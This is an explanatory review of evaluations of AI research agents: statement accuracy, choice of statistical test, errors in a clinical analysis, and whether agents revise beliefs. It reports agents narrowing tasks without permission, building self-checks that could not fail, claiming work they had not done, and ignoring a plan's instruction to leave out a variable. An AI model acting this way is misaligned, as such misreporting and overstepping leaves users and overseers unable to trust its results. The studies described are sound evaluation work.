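Published discoveries are mostly highlights, so someone has to check a sample of ordinary sentences from agents' reports to learn how far to trust them. Several teams have done this, or something close to it, but they define "correct" differently. In one test, a result is correct if a second person got the same result from the data. In another, the answer has to match a published analysis. In a third, a conclusion only has to follow from results the checker assumed to be right.

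### Kosmos: 102 statements from three reports

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers behind it. They marked 79.4% as supported. The paper gives percentages for each kind of statement, and the counts below are inferred from those percentages.

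| Kind of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The Wilson intervals give the range of true accuracies compatible with samples this small. For synthesis statements, the range is about a third to about three quarters. If synthesis and data analysis statements were equally accurate, a gap this large between them would arise by chance in only about two of a hundred samples. These calculations assume that all statements are independent, but statements from the same report share a dataset and often a line of reasoning, so the real uncertainty is larger.

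The evaluators also applied a different standard to each kind of statement. For a data-analysis statement, they analysed the dataset themselves and checked whether the central idea was correct, allowing for small differences in the numbers. One refuted statement reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of the warm mice. The evaluator's own analysis gave a p-value of about 0.3, and Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals.

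To check a literature statement, the evaluators looked for papers that supported it, and they could pass a statement that was partly supported and partly unclear. For a synthesis statement, they assumed without any analysis that the results in the report were right, and judged only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. Synthesis statements had the lowest of the three scores, even though this test ignored any errors in the underlying results.

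### Why the synthesis statements matter most

In the hospital example, "260 of the 284 short stays end at exactly 00:00" is a data-analysis statement, and "some software writes the end of a day as 24:00" is a literature statement. The surprising claim, that an update put the wrong date on midnight discharges, is a synthesis. Anyone can repeat the count or look up the time format, but if the synthesis is new, nobody has checked it before.

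If a synthesis depends on one data-analysis statement and one literature statement, and errors in the two statements and the synthesis are independent, the chance that both inputs are right and the inference is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 19 synthesis statements and many conclusions need more than two inputs. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it is bad.

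In one refuted synthesis, Kosmos concluded that cooled mice were remodelling their cell membranes in a way that could help them function in the cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones, a statistically significant difference. But the control mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group, and the evaluator doubted that such a small shift would have any effect.

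Mitchener and colleagues think the synthesis score is low probably because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that Kosmos often overstates its claims. If a run leaves 75 to 100 claims to check and a fifth are wrong, its reports contain 15 to 20 false claims that look just like the true ones.

### AutoDiscovery: valid tests of claims that may be false

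AutoDiscovery has much higher scores, but they rate its experiments and code rather than the correctness of its statements. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 175 hypotheses from one run on one dataset, a survey with columns for body mass, income and saving. Two annotators judged 98.58% of the experiments valid, meaning that the available data allowed the experiment and that it could help to confirm the hypothesis. They judged 98.01% of the implementations faithful, meaning that the code carried out the plan.

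The annotators co-wrote the paper. According to the main text, the sampled items came with their code, but the appendix lists only the plan, the analysis and a review summary as what each annotator saw. If they didn't read the code, they could have missed an error that didn't show in the output.

Even if both figures are right, they don't measure how many of the hypotheses are true. Suppose AutoDiscovery had tested whether hospital patients admitted late in the evening have had shorter stays since March. The table has the right columns, comparing averages is a sensible test, and the code would probably run as planned. The result would support the hypothesis, because the midnight error makes many of those stays look a day shorter than they were. Both annotators could correctly answer "yes" to both questions even though the claim about patients would be false.

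Chance can also make false hypotheses look supported. Suppose 50 of 500 hypotheses are true and the tests detect 40 of them. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 22 of the 450 false hypotheses would also pass. Roughly a third of the supported hypotheses would then be false, even if every experiment were valid and every program carried it out faithfully.

### P-Bench: the right decision with the wrong p-value

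An agent can also choose the wrong statistical test for the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark built to measure how often this happens, with 425 tasks on real data from economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a hypothesis, a dataset and a description of the columns, but isn't told which statistical method to use. It has to choose a method, run it, report a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect.

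In one task, the agent had to determine whether therapy by phone reduced depression among older people living alone in India. The dataset contains 3,009 measurements of 1,113 people. A test that treated these as 3,009 different people would misjudge the strength of the evidence, so the reference analysis uses a model that accounts for repeated measurements. It gives a p-value of 0.876, which is no evidence of a benefit.

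P-Bench scores each answer in two ways. The looser score requires only that the agent make the same decision as the reference analysis at the 0.05 threshold. The stricter score also requires a similar p-value. P-Bench converts both p-values to z-scores, which measure the strength of evidence on a more even scale, and the z-scores must differ by less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, for example, the agent can report anything from about 0.008 up to the 0.05 threshold.

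The table shows average success on a single attempt. A task is "hard" if its method needs careful setup or the researchers added problems, such as extreme values, to its data.

| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: p-value too | Hard: decision | Hard: p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
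| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B (2024) | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the Qwen model after training) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

On hard tasks, GPT-5.4's decisions were not much better than coin tosses. Slightly more than half of its correct decisions came with a p-value similar to the reference answer's. Some of the mismatches may come from other defensible methods, but many probably come from bad ones.

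In a cancer dataset, a few tumours with extreme values created an apparent link between the number of mutations and tumour purity. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme values but still used linear regression, which is very sensitive to them, and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant link.

### What training changed

Miao and colleagues trained an agent, Fisher-R1, on simulated datasets for which they had calculated the right answer. It first learned from worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on its own for rewards. Nine tenths of the reward depended on how close its p-value was to the correct one, and one tenth on the decision. The researchers did not reward a particular method, because more than one can be defensible.

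They then compared the smaller, 7B version with the untrained model, using one attempt at each of the 425 tasks.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision and similar p-value | 124 (29.2%) | 212 (49.9%) |
| Operational failure | 185 (43.5%) | 36 (8.5%) |
| Wrong method | 50 (11.8%) | 29 (6.8%) |

Most of the improvement came from fewer operational failures. When those failures are excluded, the success rate barely changed, from 124 of 240 (52%) to 212 of 389 (54%). This comparison slightly understates the trained model's improvement, because it probably completed harder tasks that the original had failed to complete. The trained model also got better at choosing methods. On the 55 tasks that needed a rank correlation, the kind of test that GPT-5.4 should have used on the tumours, successes rose from 7 to 42.

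Of the trained model's 213 remaining failures, 78 involved the choice or design of the statistical model, and 65 involved damaged or irregular data. The researchers found no case in which the trained model made the right analytic choices but miscalculated the p-value.

P-Bench covers only single hypotheses that somebody else has stated. It doesn't measure whether an agent corrects for running hundreds of tests, which would be necessary in an open-ended search.

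### Twenty-seven runs on one eye-disease dataset

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tracked errors through a whole analysis. Researchers at University College London had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyze data on 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. They could compare the agent's work with an already published analysis and its code. They ran the agent 27 times in three versions of Claude: an ordinary chat, a coding tool, and a more autonomous mode called Cowork.

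The study covered five stages: proposing research questions, planning the statistics, selecting and preparing the data, running the analysis, and writing up the results. In nine runs, the agent only proposed questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own plan, and in the last nine it received a finished plan.

The first two stages went well. Reviewers gave the agent's questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance, though only 3.0 for novelty, and all nine of its plans used the right kind of statistics. One part of the analysis was also dependable, as the 17 completed runs gave almost identical estimates of how long it took half the eyes to reach each outcome.

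The serious errors usually gave no warning:

- **Missing patients.** Seven of the nine runs that followed the agent's own plan analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978. The code used a strict limit, such as "less than", and left out 184 eyes that the published analysis had included.
- **A forbidden variable.** The finished plan told the agent to leave the number of injections out of one model and explained why. Several runs included it anyway. In four of the eight completed runs with this plan, the estimated effect of better starting vision was too small, with a hazard ratio of 1.22 to 1.26 instead of 1.43. (A hazard ratio of 1.43 means that eyes with five more letters of starting vision reached the outcome at a 43% higher rate.)
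- **A score that was too good.** One run split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader who saw only the score would have thought the model was better.
- **A reversed result.** The same run reversed the direction of another effect. Its summary then told readers that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for a shorter time.

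Running the agent again would not have exposed the first error, because all six chat and coding runs excluded the same number of eyes. Approving the plan would not have been enough either. One of the best plans excluded the injection count, but the agent's code for that plan put it back in. The least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of patients.

In separate sessions without the data, the researchers asked the model to recall details of the published study, and it could give the correct figure of 5,978 eyes. But during the analysis, it produced 5,794 and didn't report a discrepancy.

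Reviewers found eight of 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and seven with minor problems. The other two contained errors that could matter to patients, such as a claim that one drug worked better than another on an outcome where the published study had found no difference.

When the researchers tested the published analysis, they found that some of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical model and that its code did not account for patients who contributed data from both eyes. An agent that fixed these problems might have produced results further from the reference values and so appeared less accurate.

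### Longer analyses and newer models

Scores for data-analysis agents go out of date quickly. On BixBench, a 2025 set of biology tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the open-answer questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%, according to FutureHouse, one of the benchmark's developers. By January 2026, leading agents had high success rates on standard biology pipelines but still did little to check whether their input files were suitable, according to *BioAgent Bench* (2026).

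Many such tests compare an agent's conclusion with that of one scientist or team, who might reasonably have analysed the data differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Anthropic raised this objection to BixBench when it introduced its own benchmark, BioMysteryBench, in April 2026. The Decoder calls Anthropic's results promising but says they have important caveats.

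The most detailed recent scores for long chains of dependent steps come from *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026), which tested 12 models on 97 tasks, with 662 steps in total, drawn from published biology studies. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest average score, 0.57 out of 1, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 0.43. These scores include partial credit. Excluding multiple-choice steps, on which agents tended to guess, only 15–24% of steps scored at least 0.7 on the first attempt.

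Every model scored lower on steps that used its own earlier answers than on steps that stood alone. In a second version of the test, the agent was told when an answer had failed and could try twice more, which raised Opus 5's average to 0.67. But this feedback requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a new discovery.

### Code, choice of test or interpretation?

Code crashes are the easiest problem to notice, and training can prevent many of them. In the eye study, only one of the 18 analysis runs produced no results. Code that runs can still be wrong, as with the 83,088 rows, but the calculations seem to be the most dependable part of the work.

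More errors arise when the agent decides what to calculate: which rows to keep, which variables to include, which test to use and where to set the cut-off. These choices account for about two thirds of Fisher-R1's remaining failures. In OmicsBench, the most common failure for every model was returning far too many or far too few results, such as a list of genes several times too long. Some agents replaced the statistical filter in their instructions with their own. Shaked and Nagisetty used Opus 5 to label the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain. However, reading the code in the eye study revealed the same kind of error.

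There is less evidence on interpretation, and it is less consistent. Evaluators rejected eight of Kosmos's 19 synthesis statements, whereas only two of the 17 summaries in the eye study had serious errors. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The eye-study agent had to describe three outcomes that people had already defined, while Kosmos had to work out what its results meant. An open-ended agent that has found something unexpected faces much the same task as Kosmos.

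An error can also enter at one stage and become visible at another. The "paradoxical" claim about eyesight began in the code, though it looked like bad medical reasoning. A clinician might have caught it because the conclusion was odd. The missing 184 eyes led to no odd conclusion, so to notice them somebody would have had to compare the code with the rules for including patients.

Some of this checking takes little effort. In the original eye-study runs, the agent never tested whether its statistical models' assumptions held. When the researchers later told it to run such tests, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

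## Do the agents change their minds when the evidence goes against them?

Language models can now calculate how much a result should change a belief, but during a long investigation agents often don't revise their beliefs unless their instructions or software prompt them to. An agent that never revises its hypotheses loses the main advantage of a loop over a fixed pipeline, because its results no longer affect what it investigates next.

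### What a good change of mind looks like

To revise a belief well, an agent has to state how probable it thinks a hypothesis is, run a test that could lower that estimate, and then adjust the estimate by as much as the result justifies.

Suppose the hospital agent gives a probability of 60% to the hypothesis that the new infusion accounts for half of the short stays since March. It then opens the records of short-stay patients one at a time. If the hypothesis is true, each patient has a 50% chance of not having had the infusion. If it is false, the chance is 94%, because 6% of all patients received it. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

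New belief = P × a / [P × a + (1 − P) × b]

P is the belief before the result, a is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and b is its probability if the hypothesis is false. For one patient without the infusion:

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.94) = 0.44

Three such patients in a row lower the belief to 18%, and five lower it to 6%. An agent would be ignoring the evidence if it still reported 60% after five, and overreacting if it dropped to zero after the first. The plot of monthly infusions and short stays should hardly change the belief, because it would look much the same whether or not the hypothesis were true.

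AutoDiscovery measures its model's beliefs before and after every test because it uses the difference to guide its search. Most agents have no such step, so they have to notice without prompting that a belief needs changing.

### What the traces contained

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined traces, the full records of agents' runs, to see whether the agents revised their explanations. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the layout of a resistor network. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of which dates from September 2025.

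The figures on reasoning appear to rest on a much smaller sample of 626 traces. In a first pass, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in these traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the steps, for example from a result to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. The researchers then searched the diagrams for set patterns. A diagram of the hospital's round 3 would have a "contradicts" arrow from the count of 17 to the infusion hypothesis, and an "updates to" arrow from that hypothesis to the next one.

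Only 26% of traces contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence. In 68%, the agent collected a result and never used it, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis. It ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in just 7%.

In one run, Claude asked a tool for possible structures of a molecule and received 20, including the right one, but never used the list and instead guessed structures one by one. In another, Claude simulated the spectrum of a molecule it had proposed. The simulated spectrum showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real one showed three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and blamed the mismatch on the simulation.

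The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of results that agents ignored. Under the coding instructions, every tool output counts as evidence, however routine, and the coding model is told to leave out any arrow it is unsure about. A result counts as unused when its arrow is missing. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows, but that is weak evidence about the arrows the coding model left out.

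| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and made the most tool calls, yet it left results unused in the largest share of traces. Unused results were more common in tasks with a known procedure (82%) than in those that depended on testing hypotheses (60%). The rate of unused results probably reflects long runs with many routine outputs as well as bad reasoning.

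The 26% has a different problem because it is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and it had no reason to revise. Unresolved contradictions are better evidence that an agent sticks to its hypothesis despite the data. Claude's traces contained an unresolved contradiction less often than a revision, while GPT-4o's contained the two about equally often. Another passage in the paper puts revision at only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But even in the table, which reports higher rates, more than half of the best model's traces contain no revision.

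### How much depends on the model?

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether the language model or the software around it has more effect on an agent's success. They estimated each language model's reasoning ability from separate test questions, then fitted a statistical model to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the surrounding software for 1.5%.

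The low figure for software applies only to the two simple designs in the study, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests to tools. Neither kept a separate record of hypotheses, so the comparison can't show whether such a record would help.

To test whether examples of good reasoning helped, the researchers started new runs with part of an earlier successful run on the same task already in the agent's history. In tasks with a known procedure, the first step or two were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks that involved identifying ions and molecules, early steps helped little, and success rose only when the agent was given all but the last step or two, which left little reasoning to do.

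The opposite experiment, which started agents from the late stages of a failed run, tests more directly whether they change their minds. Their success rate on ions and molecules fell to 12% or less, compared with at least 20% on the same tasks when they started afresh. They evidently stuck with the wrong approach more often than they abandoned it, although a run that is nearly over also leaves less room for correction.

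### Models can do the sums when asked

Perhaps the models can't work out how much to change a belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented worlds, each containing eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The names were made up, so no model could recall the answer. The model received the starting probability of each class, the formulas linking classes to measurements, and the results so far. It had to state the new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

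By the last experiment, models that had to answer without reasoning first gave the true class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. When the researchers switched reasoning on, the errors almost disappeared, and Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

A harder version had no exact formula for the answer, so it required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but without tools it sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

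These findings are compatible with the poor record in the traces. Filbry and colleagues asked for new probabilities after each result, whereas the agents in the other study had to notice for themselves, somewhere in a run of 20 to 40 model calls, that a result bore on their hypothesis. The protein test also supplied formulas from which the model could calculate or estimate how probable each result was under each hypothesis. The hospital agent would have no such formulas, and would have to judge for itself how many infusion patients to expect among the short stays. (The two studies also had no models in common, so some of the difference may come from the models.)

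The list of protein classes also always included the true answer. If the hospital agent had considered only the infusion and a new discharge policy, Bayes' rule would have correctly moved its belief from the infusion to the policy, but it could not have led the agent to the clock. For that the agent needed a new hypothesis, which the protein test did not require. The researchers came closer to testing this with a game of twenty questions about animals, in which the model could add new candidates as it went. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

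Long investigations also make it harder for an agent to keep its beliefs consistent. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics and the same film scoring at least 90%. The first can't be more probable than the second. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers broke basic rules like this one in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When one conversation contained all the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of violations fell to 10%. A system that spreads its work over many sessions, as Kosmos does, therefore needs a shared record of its beliefs, or each session may start from different ones.

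### Checks that could not fail

Stronger models still have trouble in long projects. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unsolved research problems, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. The agents, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had to run the experiments and write a paper. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to review and improve their own work.

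None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, though it also graded them.

To see what went wrong, Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 runs.

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Lenient self-checking: the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met the whole requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence | 58 (91%) |
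| Too little backtracking: the agent noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it down or worked around it instead of fixing it | 34 (53%) |
| Narrowing the task: the agent ran fewer experiments, made an easier comparison or pursued a smaller goal without permission | 21 (33%) |

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched the experiments included only one of the settings. Claude then wrote a second program to check that everything had run, and built it from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 out of 41 experiments were complete, even though four planned experiments were missing. Later reviews missed the gap because they relied on the same checker.

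The agent tested its belief that the work was complete, but no result could have weakened that belief. The hospital agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed its date correction by counting the rows the correction had changed. Checking whether the number of short stays returned to 4 a month was useful because a wrong explanation would probably have failed that check.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed differently in another run. Its new method beat the standard one on part of the data, then did worse on the full dataset and on all three materials it had not been fitted to. The agent acknowledged this and, after substantial attempts to improve the method, wrote the paper anyway. It did change its mind in one sense, by admitting that the method fell short, but Lee and colleagues object that it stopped looking for a better one. That criticism is fair when a scientist has set a specific target, but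 an open-ended agent that honestly reports a failed idea and moves on may be doing the right thing.

Narrowing the task can also be reasonable if the agent reports it. The audit counted changes that agents made without permission, which they might still have disclosed in their papers. But in 68 of the 135 papers, the agent claimed work it had not done, so readers can't rely on agents to disclose their changes. If a hospital asked for a comparison of all 30 wards and the agent compared only five, someone who read "no difference between wards" wouldn't know that the other 25 had been left out.

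More time didn't solve these problems. Among papers by the same agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones.

### Making the agent write its beliefs down

If models can update their beliefs but often don't unless prompted, the software can require them to. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives an agent a registry of hypotheses and tools for changing it. Each entry has a statement, a probability, a status and a log of everything that has happened to it.

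The registry enforces several rules:

- The probability can change only when the agent attaches a piece of evidence and certifies that it is sound. The registry keeps evidence that the agent judges insufficient, but that evidence can't move the belief.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less.
- If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it can shelve it as "dormant", with a reason.
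- The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge it with others only after attaching evidence to it or reaching a verdict.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about crystals. The agent had to find out why a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms favours one crystal structure for some compounds and another for others. They compared this agent with a planning-style agent, which makes a plan, carries it out and then replans. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, and each made three runs.

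The planning-style agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of the steps that came right after a piece of evidence were belief updates. Since the language model was the same, the difference must come from the software and instructions.

But part of that difference comes from how belief updates were defined. For the agent with the protocol, an update meant using the registry's evidence tool in a way that changed a probability. The planning-style agent had no such tool, and it may have changed its mind without writing anything that the researchers' classifier would count. The experiment does show that the protocol produces a better record, but Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers, so it doesn't show whether the protocol leads to better conclusions.

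The records contain real reversals. One explanation, based on a well-known electronic effect, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent refined it, and the new version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83. The agent also tested each final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, which is a much better check than refitting the rule to compounds it had already seen.

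No hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those it rated highly severely enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones began at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for "supported", so for many of them the threshold required little further evidence.

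The protocol also works only if the model uses it. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Replaying every hypothesis against the data

In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent itself decides whether a result is sound and what it means. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes EpiCompass, a system that takes over part of that judgement. EpiCompass is designed for tasks in which every hypothesis is a formula that a computer can run.

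After each experiment, EpiCompass runs every hypothesis on all the data so far and labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or neutral. The language model uses the labels to divide belief among the hypotheses. A summary of the leading explanations and unresolved conflicts then guides the next step. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it generates four and picks one. Before it can submit a final answer, it must review the whole record, then confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

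Yu and colleagues tested the system on NewtonBench, the set of altered physical laws, with a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In a simple loop, the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief in 15.7% of runs, compared with 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and the share of laws it identified correctly rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

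This effect of software is much larger than the one Ríos-García and colleagues found, probably because EpiCompass changes what the agent does with its evidence and not just the format of its requests. The model still matters a great deal. Another model, Muse Glimmer 30B, identified 66.5% of the laws in the simple loop, more than Flash-Lite did with EpiCompass.

Belief updating was only one source of the improvement. When the researchers removed it, accuracy on NewtonBench fell from 60.9% to 57.7%, although accuracy on the simplest group of tasks rose from 78.4% to 82.4%. On a set of enzyme reactions, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 67.9%. Those percentages fit 64 and 55 successes out of 81, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Removing the final review and then the step that generates and selects hypotheses lowered the NewtonBench score further, to 47.8%.

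### What a written belief proves

A reader can establish from a good log that the agent recorded a belief of 0.35, attached a particular result, and then recorded a belief of 0.16. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's registry, nothing can overwrite an entry, and a code links each entry to the one before, so later tampering would be detectable. If the hospital agent had dismissed the count of 17 infusion patients as insufficient, its belief would not have changed, but the count and the dismissal would both be in the log, where somebody could question them.

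The log doesn't show whether the agent changed its belief by the right amount. By Bayes' rule, a fall from 0.35 to 0.16 is correct only if the result was about 2.8 times as probable with the hypothesis false as with it true. The agent has to give a reason in words, but it doesn't have to give those two probabilities. If it did, a program could recalculate the new belief, and current models can also do this calculation well. The agent could still choose probabilities to fit a belief it had already chosen.

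The log also doesn't show that a belief guided what the agent did next. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and Claude wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester. Yu and colleagues also removed the belief updates and measured the effect, which is better evidence than the log. But this removed the whole step, including the extra look at the evidence, so the recorded numbers may have contributed little.

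A more direct test would change only the numbers. If the hospital agent had recorded a belief of 60% in the infusion and 20% in a new discharge policy, somebody could copy the run, swap the two figures in the copy and let both versions continue. If one version repeatedly tests the infusion first and the other the policy, the recorded beliefs influence the agent's choices. If both start with the infusion, the figures probably don't affect what it does.

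## How can a careful-looking loop end in a false conclusion?

An agent can write sound code, update its beliefs correctly and log every step, and still report something false. A long search includes so many tests that some false hypotheses pass by chance. An agent can also analyse the same data in many defensible ways, and when earlier results influence which one it chooses, it can reach a conclusion that most of the others would not support.

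### Why surprises are so often wrong

In the earlier example of 500 hypotheses, 50 of them true, roughly a third of the findings were false even though every test was valid.

The general formula is:

False share = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

α is the significance threshold, π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power is the share of the true ones that the tests detect. In the table, α is fixed at 0.05 and power at 80%, and only π varies.

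| True hypotheses among 500 | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (50%) | 200 | 12.5 | 6% |
| 50 (10%) | 40 | 22.5 | 36% |
| 10 (2%) | 8 | 24.5 | 75% |

The tests are equally good in all three rows. The share of false findings changes because the agent chose different things to test.

This is a problem for any system that looks for improbable results. Suppose a model sorts the 500 hypotheses into 250 plausible and 250 implausible ones, and puts 45 of the 50 true hypotheses in the plausible half. That half produces 36 true findings and about 10 false ones, so 22% are false. The implausible half produces 4 true findings and about 12 false ones, so 75% are false. A system that reports only the findings its model rated implausible would discard the more reliable half. Improving the model's judgement would make the findings it reports even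 less reliable, because fewer true hypotheses would be left in the implausible half.

AutoDiscovery, which rewards surprise, has this problem in both directions. Most of its surprises were relationships that the model predicted but the tests did not detect. Suppose the model predicts 100 relationships and 90 are real. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the tests would on average miss 18 of the real relationships and correctly reject 9.5 of the other 10. About 65% of the 27.5 "surprisingly absent" relationships would therefore be real.

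A surprising result may still be worth more than an expected one if it is true. But it needs much stronger evidence, and a p-value just under 0.05 is far from sufficient.

### One question, 32 analyses

The arithmetic so far assumes a single fixed test for each hypothesis, but most questions allow many. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the new infusion shortens stays. The agent can correct the midnight discharges or leave them out, include or exclude patients who died, compare averages or medians, adjust for age or not, and use all wards or only the surgical ones. These five two-way choices give 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses, and a competent analyst could defend any of them. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the garden of forking paths.

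If the agent tries several specifications and reports the one with the smallest p-value, its chance of a false positive rises above 5%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%. Ten specifications on the same patients overlap a great deal, so the real figure would be lower. But even at 20%, the search through 500 hypotheses would produce 90 false findings. Even if all 50 true hypotheses passed, 64% of the findings would be false.

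An agent can make the same mistake while running only one test. Suppose it looks at the average stay in each of a hospital's 30 wards, sees that ward 7 has the longest, and tests only whether ward 7 differs from the rest. If ward 4 had stood out, the agent would have tested ward 4 instead. Even if the wards don't differ, the chance that at least one of 30 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The report would show only one test, so readers couldn't tell that the other 29 wards had also been candidates.

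Human analysts do this too, often without noticing. An agent in a loop does it by design, since each result determines the next query.

### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded the process in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* by giving agents opposing beliefs. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received the opposing view. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to look for a particular result.

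Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could use all the earlier results to plan the next round. It then had to choose one of the 100 specifications as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same average results on all four questions. The gap between them grew in later rounds, and again when the agents chose their final results. The beliefs therefore affected both what the agents tried and what they reported.

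For the immigration question, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and whose views were on record. Both the agents and the teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The corresponding gap among the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

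The agents' average z-scores differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A z-score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant.

The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points, so the agents' choices must have produced this gap. The gap on the real data was more than twice as large, so some of the original disagreement depended on real patterns.

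### How a belief gets into an analysis

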